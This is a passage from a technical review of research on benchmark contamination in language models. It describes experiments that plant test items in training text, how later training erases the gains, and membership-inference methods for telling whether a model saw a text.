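Magar and Schwartz ran the most detailed experiment of this kind on BERT. They used SST-5, a set of film-review sentences labelled with one of five sentiment classes. They drew 1,000 labelled sentences for fine-tuning, 1,000 test sentences to plant in the pretraining text and 1,000 to hold out. Each planted sentence ended with its label, as in "I love it! 1". They mixed copies of the planted and fine-tuning sentences into 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, pretrained the smaller BERT model on the mixture for one pass, and then fine-tuned it on the 1,000 labelled sentences.

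Memorisation here is the gap in accuracy between planted and held-out sentences before fine-tuning, and exploitation is the gap afterwards. Magar and Schwartz measured memorisation by replacing the label with a blank and checking which of the five labels the model gave the highest probability.

Both measures rose with the number of copies. At 200 copies, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. BERT is trained to predict only 15% of tokens, so even with 200 copies it had to predict each label only about 30 times. When Magar and Schwartz held the number of copies at 100 and made the label a prediction target more often, both measures rose. A next-token model has to predict the label in every copy, so the same number of copies would probably have a larger effect on GPT-2 or OPT.

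Adding more ordinary text weakened the effect. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens of Wikipedia, ten times the original amount, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation was under 1 point. The model had stored some of the labels, but this hardly helped it after fine-tuning. Across the experiments with 100 copies, memorisation led to exploitation only when it exceeded 10 points, and not always then.

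The larger BERT model memorised more labels than the smaller one in almost every comparison. The smaller model's exploitation was 2 to 6 points with little Wikipedia text and declined as the amount grew. In the larger model, exploitation appeared only at 300 million tokens and then rose to between 2 and 4 points. Magar and Schwartz averaged ten fine-tuning runs and plotted the gap for ordinary BERT models as a baseline, but these figures are not much larger than the standard error calculated above, so the opposite trends in the two models still need confirmation.

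Other details of training mattered as well:

- **Timing.** Planting the sentences in the first third of the text gave exploitation of up to 17 points. Planting them in the last third gave none, although memorisation stayed fairly high.
- **Learning rate.** This setting controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and it normally falls during training. When Magar and Schwartz held it constant, late planting had more effect on both measures.
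- **Batch size.** A batch is the group of texts the model processes before each update. With only two texts per batch, memorisation reached 49 points and exploitation 14, perhaps because each text had more influence on the update.
- **Random seed.** The amount of exploitation also depended on the random starting point for fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds that produced the most exploitation were among the three worst for accuracy on held-out sentences.

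The original BERT made about 40 passes over its corpus, so it matters whether seeing a test item on repeated passes has the same effect as including several copies of it. Magar and Schwartz tested this by continuing to train a pretrained BERT model.

| Copies in the text | Passes over the text | Times the model processed each item | Exploitation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.07 |
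| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.87 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.73 |

Five passes over 10 copies had nearly the same effect as one pass over 50. BERT was trained for about 40 passes over its corpus, so a single labelled test item in it would have had an effect closer to that of 40 copies than of one.

The models in the main experiment were much weaker than the original BERT. On held-out SST-5 sentences they scored between 33% and 37%, while ordinary BERT models with the same fine-tuning scored 45% and 48%. Memorised labels can raise a weak classifier's score more than a strong one's, so the gain of almost 40 points is not an estimate of what a well-trained model would gain.

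### Test questions with and without answers

Magar and Schwartz always added test items with their labels. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared adding the inputs alone with adding both the inputs and the answers. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile, with three runs for each version. The version with answers also included the prompt later used in testing.

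| Test | Nothing planted | Inputs only | Inputs and answers | OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment (accuracy) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions (accuracy) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| SQuAD, questions about Wikipedia (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, summaries (ROUGE-1) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 | 28.0 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary.

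The first two rows provide almost no evidence about contamination. SST-2 has two classes, and a model would score 55.8% by always answering "positive" and 44.2% by always answering "negative". All four scores lie between these values, so planting the test items may only have changed which answer the models favoured. On MMLU, which offers four options, a model that always chose A would score 22.9%.

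The SQuAD and summarisation results are more informative. Adding the answers to the training text raised the SQuAD score by 2.4 points and the summarisation score by 4.0 points, which are large gains compared with the variation between runs. On summarisation, the contaminated model also scored higher than OpenAI's model, which had far more training.

These gains may not come from recalling particular answers. Jiang and colleagues added all 11,490 test articles to the training text, each followed by the summarisation prompt and a summary, and a model could learn from these examples how to summarise any article. That would still be exploitation, because the test items caused the gain, but it differs from copying a stored summary. Because the whole test set was added, the study had no held-out items for comparison.

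Planting the inputs alone gave smaller gains on these two tests. Such a gain could come from the test items themselves or simply from extra text on similar subjects in a similar style. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, separated the two explanations. He took BERT and GPT-2 models that were already pretrained and used 25 text classification tasks. For each task, he prepared three versions of a model:

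- one with further pretraining on the unlabelled test texts
- one with further pretraining on the same number of other texts from the same dataset
- one with no further pretraining

He then fine-tuned every version on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and gave each the same test. Further pretraining on the other texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the set-up. Using the test texts instead of the other texts changed accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. The benefit therefore came from the kind of text, and using the test texts themselves made no measurable difference.

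The result held when Dubey trained GPT-2 on the texts for twice as long. It also held for Mistral 7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, which he tested by prompting, without fine-tuning. He suggests that the general benefit can still make benchmark scores misleading. If one developer's corpus contains a benchmark's unlabelled texts and another's does not, the first developer's model may do better on that benchmark without being better at similar tasks.

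Dubey's study also shows that small experiments can mislead. He repeated each comparison between 20 and 100 times with different samples, evaluating 81,000 BERT and GPT-2 models in all. When he kept only one sample per task from one of his set-ups, he had a 47% chance of finding an apparently significant effect, positive or negative, that the full data did not support.

His experiments do not cover test text that was already in the original pretraining corpus. They are also limited to classification, where the label is usually not part of the text. In SQuAD, the passage contains the words of the answer, and in summarisation, a news article contains many of the words in its summary. This may be another reason planting the inputs alone helped a little in the GPT-2 experiment.

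### Repetition and filtering in the GPT-2 experiment

Jiang and colleagues also added up to 20 copies of each test set to the training text. On SST-2, MMLU and SQuAD, scores first rose with the number of copies, began to fall at around 10, and in some cases ended lower than with no copies. The changes on SST-2 and MMLU are hard to interpret because the models did no better than guessing. For summaries, word overlap with the references kept rising, while an automatic measure of overall quality rose and then fell. The models may have been reproducing more of the reference wording while getting worse at writing. Adding copies of AG News, a news classification set, showed no clear benefit.

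For a larger model, with 774 million parameters and 19.8 billion tokens of training text, they added 60 copies of the test items with their answers. ROUGE-1 rose from 27.5 to 28.4, a smaller gain than the small model got from one copy. They trained only one model of each kind, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues removed documents that n-gram rules flagged as contaminated and trained new models on the rest. They usually removed between 3% and 20% of the tokens. Scores showed no consistent pattern, and some models did as well as the original after losing more than 30% of the text. They conclude that the rules are poor at finding the contamination that affects scores. This is plausible, since a rule used for Llama 2 flagged 76% of documents as contaminated with SQuAD at one setting, while a rule used for Google's PaLM flagged less than 0.1% at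 the settings they tried. But the corpus may instead have contained little harmful contamination, in which case even a perfect rule would have had little effect on scores.

They also used the Llama 2 rule to sort the SQuAD questions into cleaner and dirtier groups. The model with planted answers scored about the same on the cleanest group (9.9) and the dirtiest (10.2), although planting had raised its overall score. A developer who relied on this comparison would have wrongly concluded that contamination had no effect. However, the experiment slightly understates what a search can detect. The groups have the same contamination percentages for the models with and without planted items, so the rule evidently did not count the planted copies. A search of the full training text would have flagged every question.

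### Fine-tuning or direct testing

BERT was fine-tuned before each test, while GPT-2 and OPT were tested directly. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, compared the two procedures on programming tasks, such as translating Java into C# or describing what a function does. They pretrained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words as BERT does, from scratch on Java or Python code. They added test items to the training data as inputs only, outputs only, inputs and outputs separately, or matching pairs, and repeated each experiment five times.

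After full fine-tuning, none of the four ways of adding test items to the training text raised scores significantly, even when the model had processed each item with its answer about 20 times. Test items paired with their answers did raise GPT-2's scores when Yang and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning or after a small amount. Without fine-tuning, its scores for describing code rose by 15% to 67% in relative terms, depending on the language and the measure. GPT-2 was weak at programming, however, and scored under 2 out of 100 on one measure of code generation even after full fine-tuning.

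The amount of fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference from the BERT experiment. Yang and colleagues used up to 100,000 labelled examples and 50 passes, while Magar and Schwartz used 1,000 examples and three passes. Extensive fine-tuning teaches the model the task well enough that memorised answers help less, and it also changes the parameters that store those answers. Yang and colleagues also note that filling in hidden words is unlike any of their tasks, which may have made the planted pairs less helpful to RoBERTa.

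### How later training erases the gain

Text that a model trains on after seeing a test item can reduce the item's effect. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including BoolQ, HellaSwag and MMLU, and held out 10,000 of them. They inserted 4 to 144 copies of each remaining question, with its answer, at random places in the training text. They also removed near-duplicate questions, which they found in all the benchmarks, because an inserted question could otherwise reveal the answer to a held-out one.

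In the first experiment, each model's training text had about 20 tokens per parameter. A 2022 study of the Chinchilla model found that this ratio uses computing power most efficiently. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
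| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

These gains are much larger than those in the GPT-2 experiment. With four copies, the 774-million-parameter model gained over 15 points. In preliminary trials, a single copy often added only one or two points, within the margin of error.

Training on more text reduced the accuracy gained from planted test questions. With 12 copies of each question, the smallest model gained 18 points when it was trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no detectable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. To test whether forgetting was the reason, Bordt and colleagues planted all the copies in an early part of a long training run. After the model had trained on one further Chinchilla amount of text, it was still more accurate on planted questions than on held-out ones, whatever the number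 of copies. After five times as much further text, even questions with 144 copies had no advantage.

When later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the difference between planted and held-out questions shrank but did not disappear. Questions whose copies were spread evenly through training kept a larger advantage than those whose copies were concentrated near the beginning or the end.

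Bordt and colleagues then tested OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took a partly trained version, added four copies of four benchmarks to the training text, and continued training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common procedure that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay setting, the share of an update at step s that directly remains at step t is:

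w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, 99.997% of an earlier update remains after one more training step, and about 5% remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this calculation implies, and it also occurred without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues use the same calculation to estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data. They call this a heuristic, because early text also influences the course of later training. They also warn against applying their results to privacy, since a model may retain a unique string, such as a password, differently from a benchmark question.

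The Hubble experiments support the main findings with larger models. Wei and colleagues found that training on five times as much text weakened the effect of the same planted items by nearly every measure. Test items planted only in the first quarter of training had no effect on the final model, while planting them in the last quarter had more effect than spreading them throughout.

This is the opposite of the BERT result, in which early planting led to the most exploitation. The BERT runs were very short, so the model saw little later text that could make it forget the planted sentences, and the falling learning rate gave late sentences less weight. Magar and Schwartz also measured exploitation after fine-tuning, whereas the other two teams tested their models directly. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the reason for the disagreement is uncertain.

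### Tests that require written answers

In most of these experiments, a model chooses between a few given answers, so it needs only a slight preference for the right one to answer correctly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied MATH, a set of competition problems that require a written solution. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of all 5,000 test problems and their solutions to the training text, and trained separate models with 34 million to 344 million parameters for the different numbers of copies.

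With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved barely more problems than uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. One reason for the jump is that reciting a solution requires getting a long series of tokens right. If each token has a 99% chance of being correct, a model completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A small improvement in accuracy per token can therefore take a model from almost always failing to often succeeding.

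The high scores came from recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to at most 0.04%, whatever the number of copies. By contrast, Spiesberger and colleagues found gains when they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded test items. The MATH models were far too small to solve such problems by reasoning, so they could gain only recall from the planted solutions. But the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Hubble models behaved similarly. Planted items raised their accuracy on those items but did not reliably improve it on held-out ones, and planting reworded MMLU questions did not enable them to answer the originals.

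A single copy of MATH did have a clear effect on how well the models predicted the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, and fitted a curve to show how it falls with computing power C:

loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)

E is the level the loss would approach with unlimited computing power, estimated at 3.59 for uncontaminated text. Almost all the models trained with even one copy of the test items had a lower loss, so by this estimate no model trained only on the clean text could match them, however much computing power it used. The estimate depends on extrapolating the curve far beyond the measured range, but the result shows that contamination can greatly affect a model's probabilities before it affects the number of correct answers.

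Further training on new text weakened the effect here too. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test solutions for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of them, but raised it for models trained on more, apparently because those models lost some of the solutions they had memorised.

### Comparing the amounts planted

The experiments used very different amounts of contamination, which can be roughly compared by dividing the number of copies by the size of the training text.

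| Experiment | Parameters | Copies of each item | Training text (billion tokens) | Copies per billion tokens | Gain from planting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magar and Schwartz, SST-5 | 110 million | 200 | 0.06 | 3,300 | almost 40 points |
| Magar and Schwartz, SST-5 | 110 million | 100 | 0.6 | 170 | under 1 point |
| Jiang and colleagues, SQuAD | 124 million | 1 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 2.4 points (F1) |
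| Bordt and colleagues, seven tests | 124 million | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 points |
| Bordt and colleagues, seven tests | 1.6 billion | 4 | 32 | 0.13 | 15.6 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, MATH | 344 million | 10 | 6.9 | 1.5 | almost none |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, MATH | 344 million | 100 | 6.9 | 15 | near-maximum score |

BERT gained almost nothing, even though the concentration of test items was about 100 times higher than the level that raised a next-token model of similar size by almost 6 points. The training method accounts for some of this difference, since BERT had to predict each label in only 15% of the copies. Fine-tuning probably accounts for more. The tests also differed, because Bordt and colleagues' models selected the answer whose wording they assigned the highest probability, which is close to what they had learned from the planted text.

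The effect of adding test items does not depend only on their concentration in the training text. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, the larger model gained more than the smaller one, although the concentration in its training text was less than a tenth as high. When Magar and Schwartz increased the planted sentences and the Wikipedia text in the same proportion, memorisation rose.

The amounts of test data added in the MATH experiment are hard to compare with accidental leaks. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the largest model's training text and about a fifth of the smallest model's. Few real corpora would contain that much of a single benchmark.

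### Applying the results to BERT, GPT-2 and OPT

None of these experiments measures contamination in the original BERT, GPT-2 or OPT models. Estimating its effect would require knowing how many copies of each test item were in the training text, whether the answers appeared with them and when the model processed them. Nobody has this information for any of the three models.

Test items in BERT's training text probably had little effect on its scores. Its corpus of novels and Wikipedia was unlikely to contain labelled test items, and Dubey found no advantage from unlabelled ones. If the corpus did contain one copy of a labelled item, BERT would have processed it once in each of 40 passes, or 40 times among roughly 130 billion words. That is about 0.3 times per billion, and exploitation was already under 1 point at 170 copies per billion tokens. But BERT trained on the same text repeatedly,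 and Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting is incomplete without new text. The larger BERT model also showed more exploitation as the corpus grew, and nobody has tested that trend beyond 600 million tokens.

GPT-2 is more exposed to this problem because OpenAI tested it without fine-tuning. The experiments suggest that a few copies of a test item with its answer in the training text could have raised GPT-2's score on that item, while copies without the answer would have had much less effect. The experiments don't measure how often either kind of copy occurred in WebText.

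OPT's models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, but all had the same training schedule of 300 billion tokens. That is 2,400 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, 120 times the Chinchilla ratio, and only 1.7 for the largest, less than a tenth of that ratio. If Bordt and colleagues' findings extend to such sizes, a few copies of a test item seen early in training would have lost their effect on the smallest model, while the largest could have kept much of the benefit. Contamination could then make the improvement from small to large models look greater than it is. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in their experiments had 1.6 billion parameters when trained from scratch and 7 billion when they continued existing training.

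The clearest case of contamination in OPT is LAMBADA, because OPT's corpus included the novels from which the test passages were taken. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of the test items among 100 billion tokens of training text raised accuracy on three of their tests. OPT's training made fewer than two passes over the novels, but even this could have raised its LAMBADA score.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much contamination raises test scores in future models. Developers would deliberately add some test items to the training data, measure how much this raises scores on those items, and use the result to correct the scores on other items. The items would have to be added before training, so the method can't be used on the existing BERT, GPT-2 and OPT models.

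## Inferring from a model's behaviour whether it saw a text

Outsiders cannot search WebText for a page or a test item, but they can run GPT-2 and compute the probability it gives to each token of a text. Membership inference uses such outputs to guess whether the text was in the training data. Researchers call texts in the training data "members" and other texts "non-members". They call the methods "attacks" because the original concern was privacy.

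The methods below use next-token probabilities, so they apply directly to GPT-2 and OPT. BERT needs adapted versions, such as those researchers have tried on BERT models trained on hospital notes.

### Scores for a single text

Training on a text makes a model better at predicting it. The simplest membership score is therefore the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For a text x of N tokens and a model M:

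loss(x; M) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss may mean that the model was trained on x, or only that x is easy to predict. The reference score tries to correct for this by subtracting the loss of another model, R, which ideally had no access to x:

reference score = loss(x; M) − loss(x; R)

Min-K% ignores the easy tokens instead. It averages over the set S, the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities:

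Min-K% = −(1/|S|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for the tokens xᵢ in S

The idea is that an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few very surprising tokens. A lower value on any of the three scores suggests that the text was in the training data.

Suppose a ten-token sentence names Ida Venn, the invented lighthouse keeper. GPT-2 gives eight of the tokens a probability of 0.5 and the two tokens of her name 0.05 and 0.02. A reference model gives the eight the same probability but the name only 0.01 and 0.001. Both models give every token of a second, commonplace sentence a probability of 0.4. With natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss on the first sentence is:

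(8 × 0.693 + 2.996 + 3.912) / 10 ≈ 1.25

Min-20% uses only the two least likely tokens, so it is (2.996 + 3.912) / 2 ≈ 3.45.

| Score | Sentence naming Ida Venn | Commonplace sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's loss | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Reference model's loss | 1.71 | 0.92 |
| Reference score | −0.46 | 0 |
| Min-20% | 3.45 | 0.92 |

The commonplace sentence looks more likely to have been in the training data when judged by loss or Min-20%. Only the reference score points instead to the sentence with an unusual name that GPT-2 predicts better than another model does.

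Researchers have proposed many variants. One divides the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib, since repetitive text is easy to compress and predict. Another, the neighbourhood attack, subtracts the average loss of slightly altered copies of the text. According to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), Min-K%++ adjusts each token's probability for the mean and variance of the model's predictions at that position.

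### Measuring how well a score works

A tester chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores below it. The true-positive rate is the share of members flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members flagged. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold.

The AUC equals the chance that a random member has a lower score than a random non-member. If three members have losses of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 and three non-members have losses of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, the member has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

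An attack that identifies a few members with great confidence can still score poorly when its performance is averaged over all thresholds, so researchers also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, often 1%. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, a 1% false-positive rate means that ten non-members are wrongly flagged. At that rate, random guessing would correctly flag about ten members, while an attack with a 10% true-positive rate would flag 100.

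In that example, 100 of the 110 flagged texts are members. But the same attack on 100,000 web pages, of which 1,000 were members, would flag 100 members and 990 non-members. How far to trust a flag therefore depends on how likely the text was to be a member before the attack was run.

### Near-chance results for models trained on the Pile

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores on the Pythia models, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The Pile's creators had set aside a test set, so the team could draw non-members from the same sources as the members. They chose texts of more than 100 words, cut them to at most 200, and removed test texts that overlapped heavily with the training set. They released the data and code as a benchmark called MIMIR, which researchers still use widely.

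The table gives AUCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters and was trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. OPT's corpus also includes the first four sources.

| Source | Loss | Reference score | Min-K% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Pile-CC (web pages) | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.521 |
| HackerNews | 0.518 | 0.565 | 0.533 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.485 | 0.512 | 0.495 |
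| ArXiv | 0.527 | 0.555 | 0.530 |
| PubMed Central | 0.506 | 0.559 | 0.512 |
| GitHub | 0.678 | 0.559 | 0.683 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.558 | 0.521 |

No source except GitHub, a collection of computer code, gave an AUC above 0.6 with any score or model size. Larger models were slightly easier to attack; on Wikipedia, for example, the reference score's AUC rose from 0.504 for the smallest model to 0.579 for the largest. Deduplicating the training text made attacks less successful.

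The reference score did best overall, but Duan and colleagues chose the reference model by trying several, and most of the others performed poorly. A good reference model needs to be trained on the same kind of text as the target model, but not on the same texts. This is hard for GPT-2 because web collections overlap so much. The Pile, for example, contains many of GPT-2's pages, so using a reference model trained on it would shrink the difference between the two losses.

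The results are weak partly because the models processed a huge corpus only once or slightly more. In another set of models, trained for several passes over smaller collections, AUC rose with the number of passes. This suggests that BERT's training text should be easier to recognise than OPT's, since BERT made many more passes over its corpus.

Members and non-members also share a lot of wording. On average, at least about a third of the 7-grams in a held-out Wikipedia text also occurred in the training set. A held-out article may quote the same sentence as a training article, in which case the model has already seen part of it.

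The scores are also sensitive to small changes in the text. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each member with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the reference score flagged fewer than 1% of the altered members. Someone testing GPT-2 with a page from OpenWebText could have a similar problem, because WebText may contain a slightly different version of the page. The distinction between the original and the altered copy makes little sense for privacy, since changing one word would rarely remove the personal details.

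### Differences in date and subject

Earlier studies that reported AUCs above 0.7 for similar models had usually taken members from before a model's training cut-off and non-members from after it. Duan and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by changing only the Wikipedia non-members while keeping the 12-billion-parameter model and the source of the members the same.

| Non-members | Loss | Reference score | Min-K% |
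|---|---|---|---|
| Pile's own test set | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.517 |
| Test texts sharing at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training set | 0.666 | 0.677 | 0.644 |
| Articles created from August 2023 onwards | 0.680 | 0.796 | 0.719 |

The model predicts the newer articles less well because they contain names, events and phrases that were absent from the Pile. The higher AUCs therefore partly measure how new or unusual the non-members are. The middle row shows that the AUC can also rise without a change of date, if a researcher selects non-members unlike the training text.

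Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, carried this argument further by leaving out the model altogether. For eight published evaluation datasets, they built classifiers that looked only at the texts (in one case, at the captions of images). Some searched for dates. Others learned which words were more common in members from 80% of the data, and then classified the remaining 20%. These "blind" classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets, including these four:

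| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events, before 2017 and after 2022 | true positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | books known to GPT-3, and books first published from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia articles, before March 2020 and from August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
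| ArXiv, one month each | papers from February and March 2023 | true positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 found 52.3% of members, more than the best published attack did. Wording differed even between papers written a month apart. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain a label used for submissions to a particular conference or "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March.

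Some of the margins are tiny, and a blind classifier has the advantage of learning from labelled examples. But its success still invalidates the evaluation, because if someone can separate the two groups without the model, a high AUC is not evidence that an attack has extracted anything from the model. The attack might still work, but these datasets cannot show it. The problem affected much of the field. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) counted more than ten new attacks on language models within a few months, most of them evaluated on datasets assembled after the model's release.

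A difference in subject has the same effect as a difference in date. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) reviews 50 papers on detecting contamination and identifies eight assumptions behind the methods. It tests three of these: that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it was trained on, can reproduce parts of them, and is more certain how they continue. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the methods' average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.52 on every Pile source tested.

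Fu and colleagues found that ArXiv papers in the training data (members) had an average perplexity of 7.9, compared with 8.0 for non-members. This difference is small relative to the variation between individual texts, which had a standard deviation of more than 3.5. When they took members from one source and non-members from another, the AUC was high if the members came from the source that was easier to predict and low if they came from the harder one.

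The same methods did much better on some data used for fine-tuning. For one medical dataset, a perplexity score reached an AUC of 0.994 on a model trained for two passes over 3.6 GB of fine-tuning text. The scores can detect training when a model is trained repeatedly on a small dataset. Such training is closer to how people fine-tune BERT than to how GPT-2 and OPT were pretrained.

### A fairer comparison

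MIMIR avoids the date problem but has a subtler flaw. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that MIMIR's creators removed non-members that resembled training texts but did not compare non-members with one another. If two nearly identical documents both go into the training set, deduplication removes one, but if both go into the test set, both stay because neither resembles a training text. Members and non-members then differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the model. Other researchers had found that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.86 on some MIMIR splits.

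Wang and colleagues solved this by using the order of training. EleutherAI shuffled the Pythia training text and published both the order and copies of the models saved during training. The team used the copies from step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass. They drew members from the text before that step and non-members from the text after it. Because the order was random, the two groups should not differ in date, subject or repetition. As expected, four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505.

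Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 across five models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None of the AUCs was significantly above 0.5. The highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 2.5%, for an attack on the smallest model, and that attack was less effective on larger models.

These results do not rule out a very weak signal, because the standard errors are about 0.013 and an AUC of 0.52 would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The six attacks also omitted comparison with a separately trained reference model, which had been the best method in MIMIR.

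### Attacks that train many reference models

The near-chance results could mean that pretraining on a huge corpus leaves almost no trace of a single text, or that the attacks were too weak to detect the trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* using the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which needs much more computation than the earlier attacks.

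LiRA starts with a collection of texts and trains many reference models, each on a random half of it. For any given text, about half of these models were trained on it and half were not. The attacker records the loss of each model on the text and compares the target model's loss with both groups:

LiRA score = p(target's loss | trained on x) / p(target's loss | not trained on x)

Suppose the losses on one text cluster around 3.0 in models trained on it and around 3.1 in models not trained on it. A target model with a loss of 2.98 was probably trained on the text, even if 2.98 is high compared with the losses on other texts. The ordinary reference score compares the target with only one other model, so it cannot show how much the loss normally varies between models.

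Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of GPT-2's design on parts of the web collection C4. They used 128 reference models per attack, since doubling the number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Members (the texts a model was trained on) and non-members were random halves of the same collection, so an attack could not tell them apart by date or subject. In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio.

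| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The attack clearly beat guessing, so a single pass leaves a detectable trace of at least some texts, but it never reached an AUC of 0.7 under these conditions. The team had not expected the way the results varied with model size, and suggests that small differences between training runs may partly explain it.

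Changing the training conditions made more difference. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained in one pass, but 0.744 after two passes over half as much text. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts from late in training were easier to identify than early ones, which fits the evidence of forgetting in the experiments with planted test items. Longer texts were also easier to identify.

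When models of different sizes were trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the true-positive rate rose steadily with size. This setup is closer to that of GPT-2 and OPT, since the models in each family shared a corpus. The result suggests that the largest model in each family is the most vulnerable to this kind of attack, although the experiment did not include GPT-2's corpus or models as large as the largest OPT models.

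The attack's verdicts on individual texts remained unreliable. The 140-million-parameter model's training set held about 7 million texts, but of the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently classed as members of that set, 287 were not. For many other texts, the verdict could change with the order in which the model processed its training data. Texts that could be identified as members were also no easier to extract word for word.

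The study therefore did more to explain the earlier failures, which were partly due to weak attacks, than to help outsiders tell whether a model saw a text. LiRA requires an attacker to train many models like the target on similar text, some with the text in question and some without it. For GPT-2, the best available substitute for the original corpus is OpenWebText, which differs considerably from it. Wang and colleagues left LiRA out of their comparison because it requires so much computation.

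### Testing for the order of a benchmark

A test set contains hundreds or thousands of items, so a tester can combine many weak signals. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this that uses the order in which a benchmark's file lists its items and doesn't need any texts known to be absent from the training data.

If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason for a model that was not trained on the file to give that order a higher probability than any other. A model that was trained on the file may have learned that question 18 follows question 17. It would then predict question 18 more easily after question 17, and give the whole file a higher probability in its published order than after shuffling.

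The basic version computes the probability of the published order and of m random shuffles:

p = (1 + number of shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + m)

If the model gives two of 99 shuffles a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is (1 + 2) / (1 + 99) = 0.03. A model that was not trained on the file would give a result at least this extreme 3% of the time. This holds however good the model is and however easy the questions are, because every shuffle contains the same questions.

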